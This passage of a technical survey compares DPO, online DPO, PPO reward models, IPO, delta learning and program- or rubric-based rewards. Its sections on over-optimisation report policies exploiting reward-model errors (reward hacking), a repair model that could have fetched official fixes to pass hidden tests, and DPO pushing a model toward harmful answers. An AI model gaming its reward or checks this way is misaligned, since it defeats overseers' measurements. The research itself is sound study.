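They then tested two tasks where the advantage should disappear. In one, the models wrote two-word summaries, which should be about as simple to write as to judge. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by at most about 1 percentage point. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words in a summary also appear, in the same order, in a human-written one. A perfect judge would have to store the human summary of every post, and a model with that information could copy it out. Online DPO brought no improvement here, although another pass of offline DPO brought a little.

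### How much of the hypothesis survives

These results fit the hypothesis, but a simpler account fits them too. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) breaks the gain from choosing the better of two responses into the judge's skill and the variety in the responses:

gain = average of (difference in quality × (chance of picking the better response − ½))

If two responses differ in quality by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge picks the better one 75% of the time, the gain over picking at random is 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.05. The gain is zero if the judge is no better than chance or if the responses are equally good. Two-word summaries leave little room for variety, especially at the low sampling temperature Swamy and colleagues used. ROUGE-L makes judging hard because it measures overlap with a human summary that the reward model isn't given. Using either two-word summaries or ROUGE-L would therefore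 reduce the benefit of fresh samples, regardless of whether a reward is easier to learn than a policy.

The evidence from small reward models is also incomplete, because it shows that a small network can rank summaries but not that a policy needs a larger network or more data to learn the same preferences. Noisy labels could also limit reward models of all sizes to about the same accuracy. If a simple reward model narrows the search, online DPO should have beaten offline DPO on the narrow dataset too, at least when both started from the fine-tuned model.

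Another objection comes from the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment by Razin and colleagues, in which policies learned to judge routes without learning to write them. This result counts against the view of Swamy and colleagues, who take the implicit reward's poorer predictions as a sign that a policy has to learn something harder.

This objection doesn't refute the claim about the final policy. Fitting preference pairs may not be enough to produce good text if a policy can rank responses well but still write poor ones. Tang and colleagues found that their offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly and their online policies less than half, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Offline training also lowered the probability of the dataset's winning responses, though it lowered the probability of the losing ones more.

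Experiments from 2026 give mixed evidence for the idea that verification needs less data than generation. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), models that learned invented facts through fine-tuning could recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed with more exposure. This supports the idea, although the task was recalling facts rather than satisfying preferences. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge its own solutions had limited success, and using it as the reward model did not improve the policy. The main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter judge instead. Judges of that size worked better when trained on the policy's own responses than on those of a weaker or stronger model.

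Good evidence shows that a separate reward model can sometimes learn more from a set of preference pairs than DPO does, and that fresh samples transfer that advantage to the policy. The stronger claim, that this happens because rewards are simpler than policies, is plausible but unproven.

### Online DPO

Online DPO applies these findings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version that makes new best-and-worst pairs at every training step from responses the current policy has just generated.

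The method keeps DPO's simple loss and doesn't need PPO's value function, but unlike DPO, it requires sampling and a separate judge. The judge can be a language model instead of a reward model. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a version called online AI feedback, in which the policy generates two responses and a language model picks the better one.

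Online DPO's results depend on the quality of the judge. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that online DPO did much worse when a weak language model fine-tuned to label preferences replaced a dedicated reward model. Both judges were built on models with about half a billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference. The paper suggests that such a judge needs continual updates as the policy changes.

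Online DPO also can't reward a response that the policy never writes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) therefore describes the method mainly as a way to reshape existing behaviour. If the starting model never solves a type of problem, ranking its failed attempts may not lead it to a solution, and developers may need examples from another source.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to keep sampling, based on how coverage changes during training. As the policy improves, it writes good responses more often, so its next batch of comparisons is more informative. The paper proves that any method limited to comparisons from the starting model can have an exponentially larger overhead.

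A protein-structure experiment in *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) fits that prediction. It compared online and offline DPO with the same number of evaluations by an oracle, a scorer treated as correct. It measured results by TM-score, which is 1 when a predicted structure matches the target exactly. With 100 evaluations, the two methods did about equally well. With 1,000, online DPO averaged 0.71, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 whatever the budget. The experiment used one protein and no learned reward model, so it shows the value of fresh samples with reliable labels, but not how much of that value would remain with an imperfect judge.

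Developers can get some of the benefit of fresh samples without sampling during training. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes research agents trained with offline DPO to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning. Before DPO, the fine-tuned starting model attempts each task several times, and the two best and two worst attempts form four preference pairs, for about 21,000 pairs in all. The dataset then stays fixed, but its responses come from the same model that DPO will train. Tang and colleagues found this property the most useful in offline data.

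## How each method exploits errors in its reward

Fresh samples help a policy only while the reward model's scores for them are roughly right. Every reward model overrates some responses, and training makes the policy more likely to produce them. After enough training, the quality that the score is meant to measure begins to fall while the score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its policies also get worse when training goes too far.

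### Measuring over-optimisation

Measuring this effect takes a very large number of quality judgments, and human judgments are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model in place of people. They treated the scores of this "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to measure the real improvement.

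They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the proxy score kept rising as the KL divergence from the starting policy grew, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b × d)
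- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a sets the early gain and b sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, best-of-n sampling would reach its highest gold score, 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25 and lose the whole gain by 25. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

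Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve it. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but both reached their peak scores at almost the same KL divergence.

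The KL penalty slowed the policy's movement but didn't change the gold score at any given KL divergence, so it worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to responses unlike those the proxy trained on. For instance, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If a proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, the true reward still rises on average by half as much as the proxy score.

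### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size, but *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. The study repeated their design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could produce grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from the smallest dataset to the largest, raises that square root by only 40%.

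They derive the formula from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed. The average gain in true reward can then be no larger than

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and a p of 0.01, the logarithm is 8.7. Allowing a KL divergence above 8.7 can't raise the limit, and it gives the policy more room to exploit errors. Ten times as many comparisons would justify an increase of only about 2.3.

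Under these assumptions, the limit applies to any policy chosen using the comparisons, with or without a reward model, so it also applies to DPO. But the assumptions are severe. Because the rewards are independent, a comparison gives no information about similar responses outside the dataset, whereas real reward models can generalise to them. The experiments support the slow growth better than the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as its square root, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Aouad and colleagues also tested only best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing samples, and did not train a policy.

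### Over-optimisation in DPO

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in methods without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and the SLiC loss. For each combination of model size and method, they tried seven values of beta, which produced policies at a wide range of KL divergences. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

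Win rates rose with KL divergence at first and then fell. Policies with a low beta, which could move far from the reference model, often did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more resistant and showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d was about as accurate.

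The similar curves may have different causes. PPO can find new text that the reward model overrates, but DPO doesn't sample new text during training. Rafailov and colleagues attribute DPO's curve to its loss, which doesn't fully determine the probabilities of responses outside the dataset, as with the runaway policy in the earlier three-response example. When they trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences of choices, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside that pair.

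Over-optimisation is also hard to detect from DPO's training statistics. Among policies of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy could easily choose one that writes worse summaries than others.

### When the chosen response loses probability

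DPO's loss can improve while the chosen response becomes less likely, and the lost probability may go to a response that nobody wants. Suppose a model can answer a question with "No", "Never" or "Yes", and labellers prefer "No" to "Never". The model can adjust its answer only by moving along a scale of agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. Moving up the scale makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", but it also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both.

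| | Before training | Intended result | Result of moving up the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "No" | 0.600 | 0.774 | 0.029 |
| Probability of "Never" | 0.200 | 0.026 | 0.001 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.970 |
| DPO loss (beta = 1) | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both results make "No" 30 times as likely as "Never", so the loss is the same. But in one of them, the model nearly always gives the opposite of the preferred answer.

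Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found this behaviour in real models and named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-word responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers whose probability rose most. Replacing DPO with IPO gave similar results.

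Their explanation resembles the scale in the example. A language model stores a list of numbers for each word it can output, and a DPO step moves the model's internal state in the direction of the chosen word's list minus the rejected word's. If the two words have similar meanings, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen word and may point towards its opposite.

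Longer responses can have the same problem. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. The team identified the pairs most responsible with a score that compares the model's internal representations of the two responses:

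score = (sum for chosen) · (sum for rejected) − ‖sum for chosen‖²

Each sum is over the representations of all the tokens in a response, and a high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals more effectively than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

Displacement is harmless when the lost probability goes to a paraphrase of the chosen response, and some loss may be normal. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, so almost any later change makes those responses less likely on average. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates rose at first while the chosen responses lost probability, and fell only later. Lambert says the practical effect of displacement is not well known, though it may help explain why online methods can beat DPO.

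In two-stage RLHF, the reward model would score "Yes" as soon as the policy started to write it. That helps only if the score is right. A reward model that had learned only to prefer answers higher on the agreement scale would give "Yes" the highest score.

### One-sided labels and IPO

Another failure occurs when all the labels for a pair of responses agree, as they do in most datasets because each pair has only one label. If labellers always choose response A over response B, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite. DPO's optimal policy then gives B zero probability whatever the value of beta, so the KL penalty no longer limits how far the policy moves from the reference model on that pair.

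A separate reward model is trained on the same labels but may overfit them less in practice. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarises an argument by Azar and colleagues that fitting a reward model adds regularisation that DPO loses. If the reward model's training stops early, its scores are finite, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model.

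Azar and colleagues' alternative is identity preference optimisation (IPO). Instead of maximising a Bradley–Terry reward, it maximises the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed comparison policy, minus the KL penalty. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect. The resulting loss is a squared error:

loss = (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected − 1/(2β))²

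With a beta of 0.1, the target for the gap between the log-ratios is 5. The loss increases if the gap grows past that, which limits how far training widens it. If the data contains several labels for the same pair and the labellers disagree, the target shrinks. For example, if 73% choose A and 27% choose B, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.3.

IPO's fixed target prevents the infinite gap but doesn't fix the other problems. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO sets the same target for every pair, so it pushes too hard when the two responses are close in quality and too little when one is clearly better. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) explains that the target may also be too small to change which response the policy favours. If the reference model's log-probability is 20 higher for the rejected response than for the preferred one, meeting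 a target of 5 still leaves the rejected response ahead by 15. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, not either probability itself, so likelihood displacement can still occur.

### EXPO's case against the implicit reward

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, argue that the problem comes from rewriting the reward in terms of the policy. Suppose the reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. A good training method would improve the model on the poor prompts without changing it on the rest. Hu and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that if DPO, IPO or any of a broad family of related losses moves the policy closer to the ideal on the poor prompts, it must also move the policy away from the ideal on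 the good ones.

Suppose 73% of people prefer response A to response B, and the reference model already gives A 73% of the time. If the ideal policy reproduces people's preferences in proportion, nothing needs to change. But with a beta of 1, DPO adds a reward gap of 1 to the reference model's log-odds of A over B, and the resulting policy gives A 88% of the time.

Ordinary RLHF would do the same, so the example counts against the objective both methods share, and using a separate reward model wouldn't fix it. Someone who wants the policy to favour the more popular response may not consider this a fault.

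Hu and colleagues also want a training method's main setting to move the policy between the reference model and one that reproduces the full spread of human preferences. But as DPO's main setting, beta, approaches zero, its ideal policy gives only the top-ranked response. Hu and colleagues' method, EXPO, drops the implicit reward and uses losses designed to meet these requirements directly. It had higher win rates than the DPO-based methods they tested, and it also needs no separate reward model.

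### Making a reward model pessimistic

A separate reward model can be repaired before any policy trains against it. One way is to make it pessimistic, so that it gives low scores to responses it has little evidence about. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this with an extra stage of training called PET:

1. A fine-tuned model writes 64 responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.
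2. Training lowers that response's score relative to a response from the reference model.
3. Training also keeps the reward model accurate on the original preference pairs, so it can lower only the scores that the data doesn't support.

The team tested PET on Reddit summaries with 1-billion-parameter Pythia models. A larger language model compared the summaries with human-written ones.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without penalty | KL divergence |
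|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, PPO ruined the policy trained on the ordinary reward model but not the one trained on the pessimistic model. This is strong evidence that PET removed many of the errors PPO would otherwise have exploited. The result also shows that a policy can move very far from the reference model and still write good summaries. However, the practical gain was small, with the best pessimistic result only 0.6 points above ordinary PPO with a KL penalty.

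Xu and colleagues also prove that best-of-n sampling with the pessimistic model does nearly as well as best-of-n sampling with any other reward model, given enough data. The proof assumes that the reward model class contains the true reward and that the dataset covers the policy used for comparison. PET does not protect against mistakes that the labellers share.

Another common fix is to train several reward models and use their average or lowest score, so that the policy has to exploit errors in all of them at once. This helps when the models make different mistakes. The title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues states that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

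### When fixing one bias creates another

Developers often correct a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, by subtracting it from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that this can lead the model being trained to exploit a different bias instead. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. In some runs they deducted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens.

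| Measure | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test and the response length would have judged the penalty a success. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so reinforcement learning alone was not the cause.

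Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound confident. The experiment shows that the penalty caused the changes, but it's less clear how much of the lost accuracy came from these effects and how much came from the answers being shorter.

Standard reward model tests can't detect the problem reliably, because they use a fixed set of responses and the trained policy writes different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shifted bias and an overcorrection can all get the same scores on such a test, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. In their proof, changing only the reference model is enough to produce these different outcomes.

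They also retested a published method that adjusts rewards for length. Across all prompts together, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter responses, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

One paper surveyed 30 published works and found none that reported enough evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias without shifting it. It recommends testing a corrected reward model with best-of-n sampling or a short training run, starting from at least two different reference models, and then measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as correctness. These tests can find only the biases that someone has thought to measure. The same analysis covers DPO, where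 a correction changes the implicit reward.

### What an overseer can check

The main advantage of a separate reward model for someone overseeing training is that they can test it before the policy is trained. They can give it pairs of responses that differ only in length or tone, or use best-of-n sampling to find responses it overrates. If it fails, the developer can retrain it or combine it with others without affecting the policy. If the developer uses the reward model to filter a finished policy's responses, they can also replace it at any time without retraining the policy. But if the policy has already trained against a faulty reward model, replacing that model won't undo what the policy has learned.

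DPO gives an overseer fewer opportunities to detect and correct reward errors than a separate reward model does. Before training, the overseer can look for bias in the preference pairs and remove pairs whose responses are too similar. During training, they can track the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses and the KL divergence on fresh samples. They can also inspect the implicit reward, but correcting it means retraining the policy, and building an ensemble of implicit rewards means training several policies.

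The implicit reward is also a poor check on the policy that defines it, because it is high for exactly those responses that training has made more likely, whether or not they are good. In the example with three answers, the wrong answer, "Yes", ends up with an implicit reward of 1.6, while "No" ends up with −3.0. An overseer needs a person or another model to detect the mistake.

A reward model used in PPO has a similar weakness after training, because the policy has learned to score well on it. Gao and colleagues could see the decline in quality only because they had a gold model that was not used in the optimisation. Developers have no gold model, but they can keep a second reward model out of training and use it to check either kind of policy. This check will miss any errors the two models share, which are likely if both learned from the same labels.

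## What developers use in place of a learned reward model, or beside it

DPO needs labelled pairs, and reinforcement learning needs a source of rewards. In the recipes developers published in 2025 and 2026, people seldom supply either directly. Instead, language models label preference pairs, programs check answers, and judge models grade responses against written criteria. Some developers label pairs without grading any individual response. Developers still use learned reward models, mainly for open-ended conversation and writing.

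### Language models as labellers

According to Lambert, UltraFeedback was the first of the popular datasets in which a strong language model rates other models' responses. Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published their full training recipe in November 2024, expanded the method. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, describe how its preference data came about:

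1. The developers collected 271,000 prompts.
2. A pool of models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, answered them.
3. GPT-4o scored the answers.
4. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen response, and a lower-scoring one became the rejected response.

Scoring with GPT-4o cost about $10,000, or less than 4 cents per prompt. The developers then trained the model on the preference pairs with DPO. They didn't train a reward model for this step, but GPT-4o's scores had already served much of the same purpose.

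The judge's errors stay in such a dataset. Lambert points out that models like GPT-4 tend to favour long answers and answers that resemble their own, so a chosen response is somewhat more likely to come from an OpenAI model or one with a similar style. The policy can learn that style along with the quality. To label responses that the policy writes later, a developer has to run the judge again, as online DPO does.

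The pool of models that generated responses for Tülu 3's preference data included the model being trained. Lambert says datasets of that period supported this practice, because DPO then adjusts the kind of text the model actually writes. He also recommends DPO on machine-labelled pairs as a starting point for most practitioners, since it is simple and performs well compared with reinforcement learning on preferences. Meta and Nvidia had earlier used DPO or its variants to train Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron-4 340B, respectively.

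### Delta learning

The "delta" in delta learning is the difference in quality between two responses. Geng and colleagues proposed that training on a preference pair can improve a model even if it already writes better responses than both in the pair, as long as one is better than the other. Training such a model to imitate the better response would make it worse.

Their simplest experiment used an artificial goal, the number of bold headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. After supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO training that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading, because the labels favored more headings but set no limit. When the team reversed the labels, it wrote 1.1.

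General quality changed in the same way, though much less. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Training it to prefer its own responses to those of the 3-billion-parameter model raised the average to 64.3, while training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. Supervised fine-tuning on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7.

The team then rebuilt Tülu 3's preference data using only models with at most 3 billion parameters. They kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model. One small model wrote all the chosen responses, and a smaller model from the same family wrote all the rejected ones.

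| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Trained model's average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, with GPT-4o choosing | – | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best small-model data matched the original. Its labels came from a size rule that always preferred the 3-billion-parameter model's response to the 1.5-billion-parameter model's, which removed the need to judge each pair separately. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead made little difference, even though GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on only 80.5% of the pairs.

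Geng and colleagues found that the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses mattered more than the quality of the chosen response. They built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. The trained model improved as the average gap in ratings grew to about 0.55, but larger gaps brought no further gain. Two datasets made the model worse, both with chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. DPO lowered the probability of both responses in these pairs, which may be especially harmful when both are much better than the trained model's own responses.

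### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the idea for a simple classifier, which labels a point according to which side of a plane it falls on. The true labels correspond to one direction in space, and a classifier is more accurate the closer its own direction is to that one. Let α be the cosine of the angle between them, so that α is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses. Training moves the student towards the better teacher's direction and away from the worse teacher's. It improves the student if

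(α_better − α_worse) × (1 − α_student²) > α_student × overlap

where the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own errors.

A student with an α of 0.8 classifies 80% of points correctly, and teachers with an α of 0.5 and 0.3 classify 67% and 60% correctly. The left side is then 0.072, so the student improves if the overlap is below 0.09. In 1,000 dimensions, errors in random directions would typically have an overlap of about 0.02. Most pairs of teachers therefore help, provided training stops before the student learns their errors.

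Language models from the same family may make systematic, related errors because they learn from similar data. The larger model may also differ from the smaller one as consistently in style as in quality.

### Delta learning in Olmo 3, and evidence against it

The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 independently paired Qwen 3 32B with Qwen 3 0.6B. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a practical reason, which is that the Olmo 3 reasoning model needed examples with long chains of written reasoning, and too few open models produced them to make up a varied pool like Tülu 3's.

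A 7-billion-parameter development version of Olmo 3 averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning. Further fine-tuning on the Qwen 3 32B responses lowered the average to 64.5, although Qwen 3 32B itself scored 83.2. DPO on the same responses, each paired with one from the 0.6-billion-parameter model, raised the average to 72.9. For their non-reasoning model, the developers added pairs that a language model had labelled, and found that the two kinds of data complemented each other.

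Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found much weaker results. They took the judge-labelled dataset built for OLMo 2 1B and replaced its responses with ones from a single pair of models, trying several pairs. The original data raised OLMo 2 1B's average score by 4.8 points, while the single-pair data lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Geng and colleagues had found that their data slightly outperformed the judge-labelled set on OLMo 2 7B, 55.0 to 54.8. The studies differed in generating models, training settings and the size of the model trained, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

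Curci and colleagues blame stylistic shortcuts. If one model always writes the chosen response, the chance of guessing the label correctly from a single feature of style is

½ + ½ × |p_chosen − p_rejected|

where the two values of p are the shares of each model's responses that have the feature. If the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 80% of the time. More data doesn't weaken the shortcut, because every pair has the same bias.

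Such shortcuts were easy to find. With Qwen 3 4B and 0.6B, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in the original dataset. For another pair of models' answers to school mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only formatting separated chosen from rejected responses perfectly. Policies trained on single-pair data also ranked their training pairs far more accurately but did no better on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic differences and retrain, so the evidence that these differences cause the poor results is indirect.

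Drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, helped three of the four models tested. Gemma 2 2B's average gain, for example, rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points but remained well below the gain from judge-labelled data.

Two other studies complicate the question of what the labels contribute:

- *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on pairs of mathematics solutions, all written by a smaller Nemotron. Its score rose from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, whichever response was correct. Even pairs with a wrong solution chosen over a right one helped, so correctness was not the main thing the model learned from.
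- *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compared size-based labels with known answers. Where only one response was correct, the size rule picked it in 84% to 89% of pairs from agent tasks but only about 66% of pairs from reasoning tasks. In one case, preferring a 7-billion-parameter search model to its 3-billion-parameter sibling made the student worse.

A label can therefore contain very little information and still be useful, but developers can't count on this for every pair of models. They also need evidence, such as benchmark results, that one model is better at the tasks in question.

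### Rewards from programs

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a fixed, rule-based check, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it. The check can supply information that preference pairs lack, such as the correct answer to a problem. Olmo 3 used three kinds:

| Task | What the program checks | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether the final answer equals the reference answer | 0 or 1 |
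| Programming | Whether the code passes a set of tests | 0 or 1, or the share of tests passed |
| Precise instructions | Whether the response meets every stated constraint | 0 or 1 |

The reinforcement learning algorithm samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts their average reward from the reward of each response. If three of eight solutions are correct, the correct ones count as +0.625 and the others as −0.375. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the Olmo 3 developers therefore removed problems that it already solved in more than five of eight attempts.

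RLVR complements DPO. In a single set of runs with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the average benchmark score was 70.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with RLVR added and 74.1 with both. RLVR took much more computation than DPO because the model has to generate long solutions throughout training. For this model, generating responses took about 14 times as much computation as updating the weights.

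*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with rewards from programs or written grading criteria as a standard training stage. Its experiments trained the model on one set of tasks at a time. Training on a set of software engineering tasks raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a programming benchmark, from 86.9% to 92.1%.

A program can check only what someone has specified, so it can count words or run code but can't tell whether advice is tactful or a story is good. Policies can also exploit gaps in the check. When Nvidia trained a model to repair software, the reward depended on hidden tests, and the model could have found the official repair in the project's history or on the internet. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia deleted the later history from each copy of the project and blocked attempts to download it.

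Training on only one kind of check can harm other abilities. When the Olmo 3 developers rewarded a model only for following precise instructions, its scores for following them rose, but its scores on AlpacaEval, which measures general conversation, fell. Mixing in other tasks, including conversations graded by a language model, prevented the fall in that experiment. In a longer run of the 32-billion-parameter model, however, the AlpacaEval score fell again, from 74.2 to 69.1 between training steps 750 and 2,300, while the score on a test of unfamiliar instructions rose from 47.6 to 68.1.

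### Judges that read written criteria

When no program can check a response, a language model can grade it during reinforcement learning. For conversation, the Olmo 3 developers asked Qwen 3 32B to give each response a score between 0 and 1, and showed it a reference answer when they had one. Other developers give the judge a rubric, a list of things a good response should contain. A rubric for a medical question might require the right diagnosis, a warning about side effects and advice on when to see a doctor.

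Training a model with rubric rewards can work better than training it to imitate responses written to satisfy the rubrics. *CriPO* (2026) trained Qwen 3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. Reinforcement learning on the rubric scores raised average results by about 4 to 5 points. Supervised fine-tuning on such responses left the models worse than before on most benchmarks.

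Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* uses a separately trained generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. The judge reads a conversation and two responses, then scores each response and ranks the pair. Developers can also give it written principles to apply, so they can change what they reward from one round of training to the next without retraining it.

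The developers built the judge from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself because stronger policies had become better at exploiting weaker judges. Using judges that reason before judging reduced the problem but didn't solve it. A judge much smaller than the policy, like InstructGPT's, may therefore not always be enough.

Pairwise judging also takes a lot of computation. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 judge to compare every pair of responses to a prompt, so 16 responses would require 120 comparisons. The policy can also lose earlier gains at this stage. When the developers trained it both with and without written reasoning, its instruction following dropped so much that they couldn't fully recover the gains from RLVR, so they trained only with reasoning.

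DeepSeek went further and dropped the separate judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that its developers "dispense with these conventional scalar-based reward models". For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself grades responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains its judging along with its writing. DeepSeek says this produces robust scores from only a small set of human annotations. As in DPO, one network is both policy and judge, but it judges by reasoning about a response, while DPO relies on the probability of the response's words. Razin and colleagues found that this difference can matter a great deal when responses use unfamiliar wording.

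A policy that judges its own outputs may miss the same errors when grading that it missed when writing. Self-judging may also need a more capable model than the 1.7-billion-parameter one that failed as its own judge in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*.

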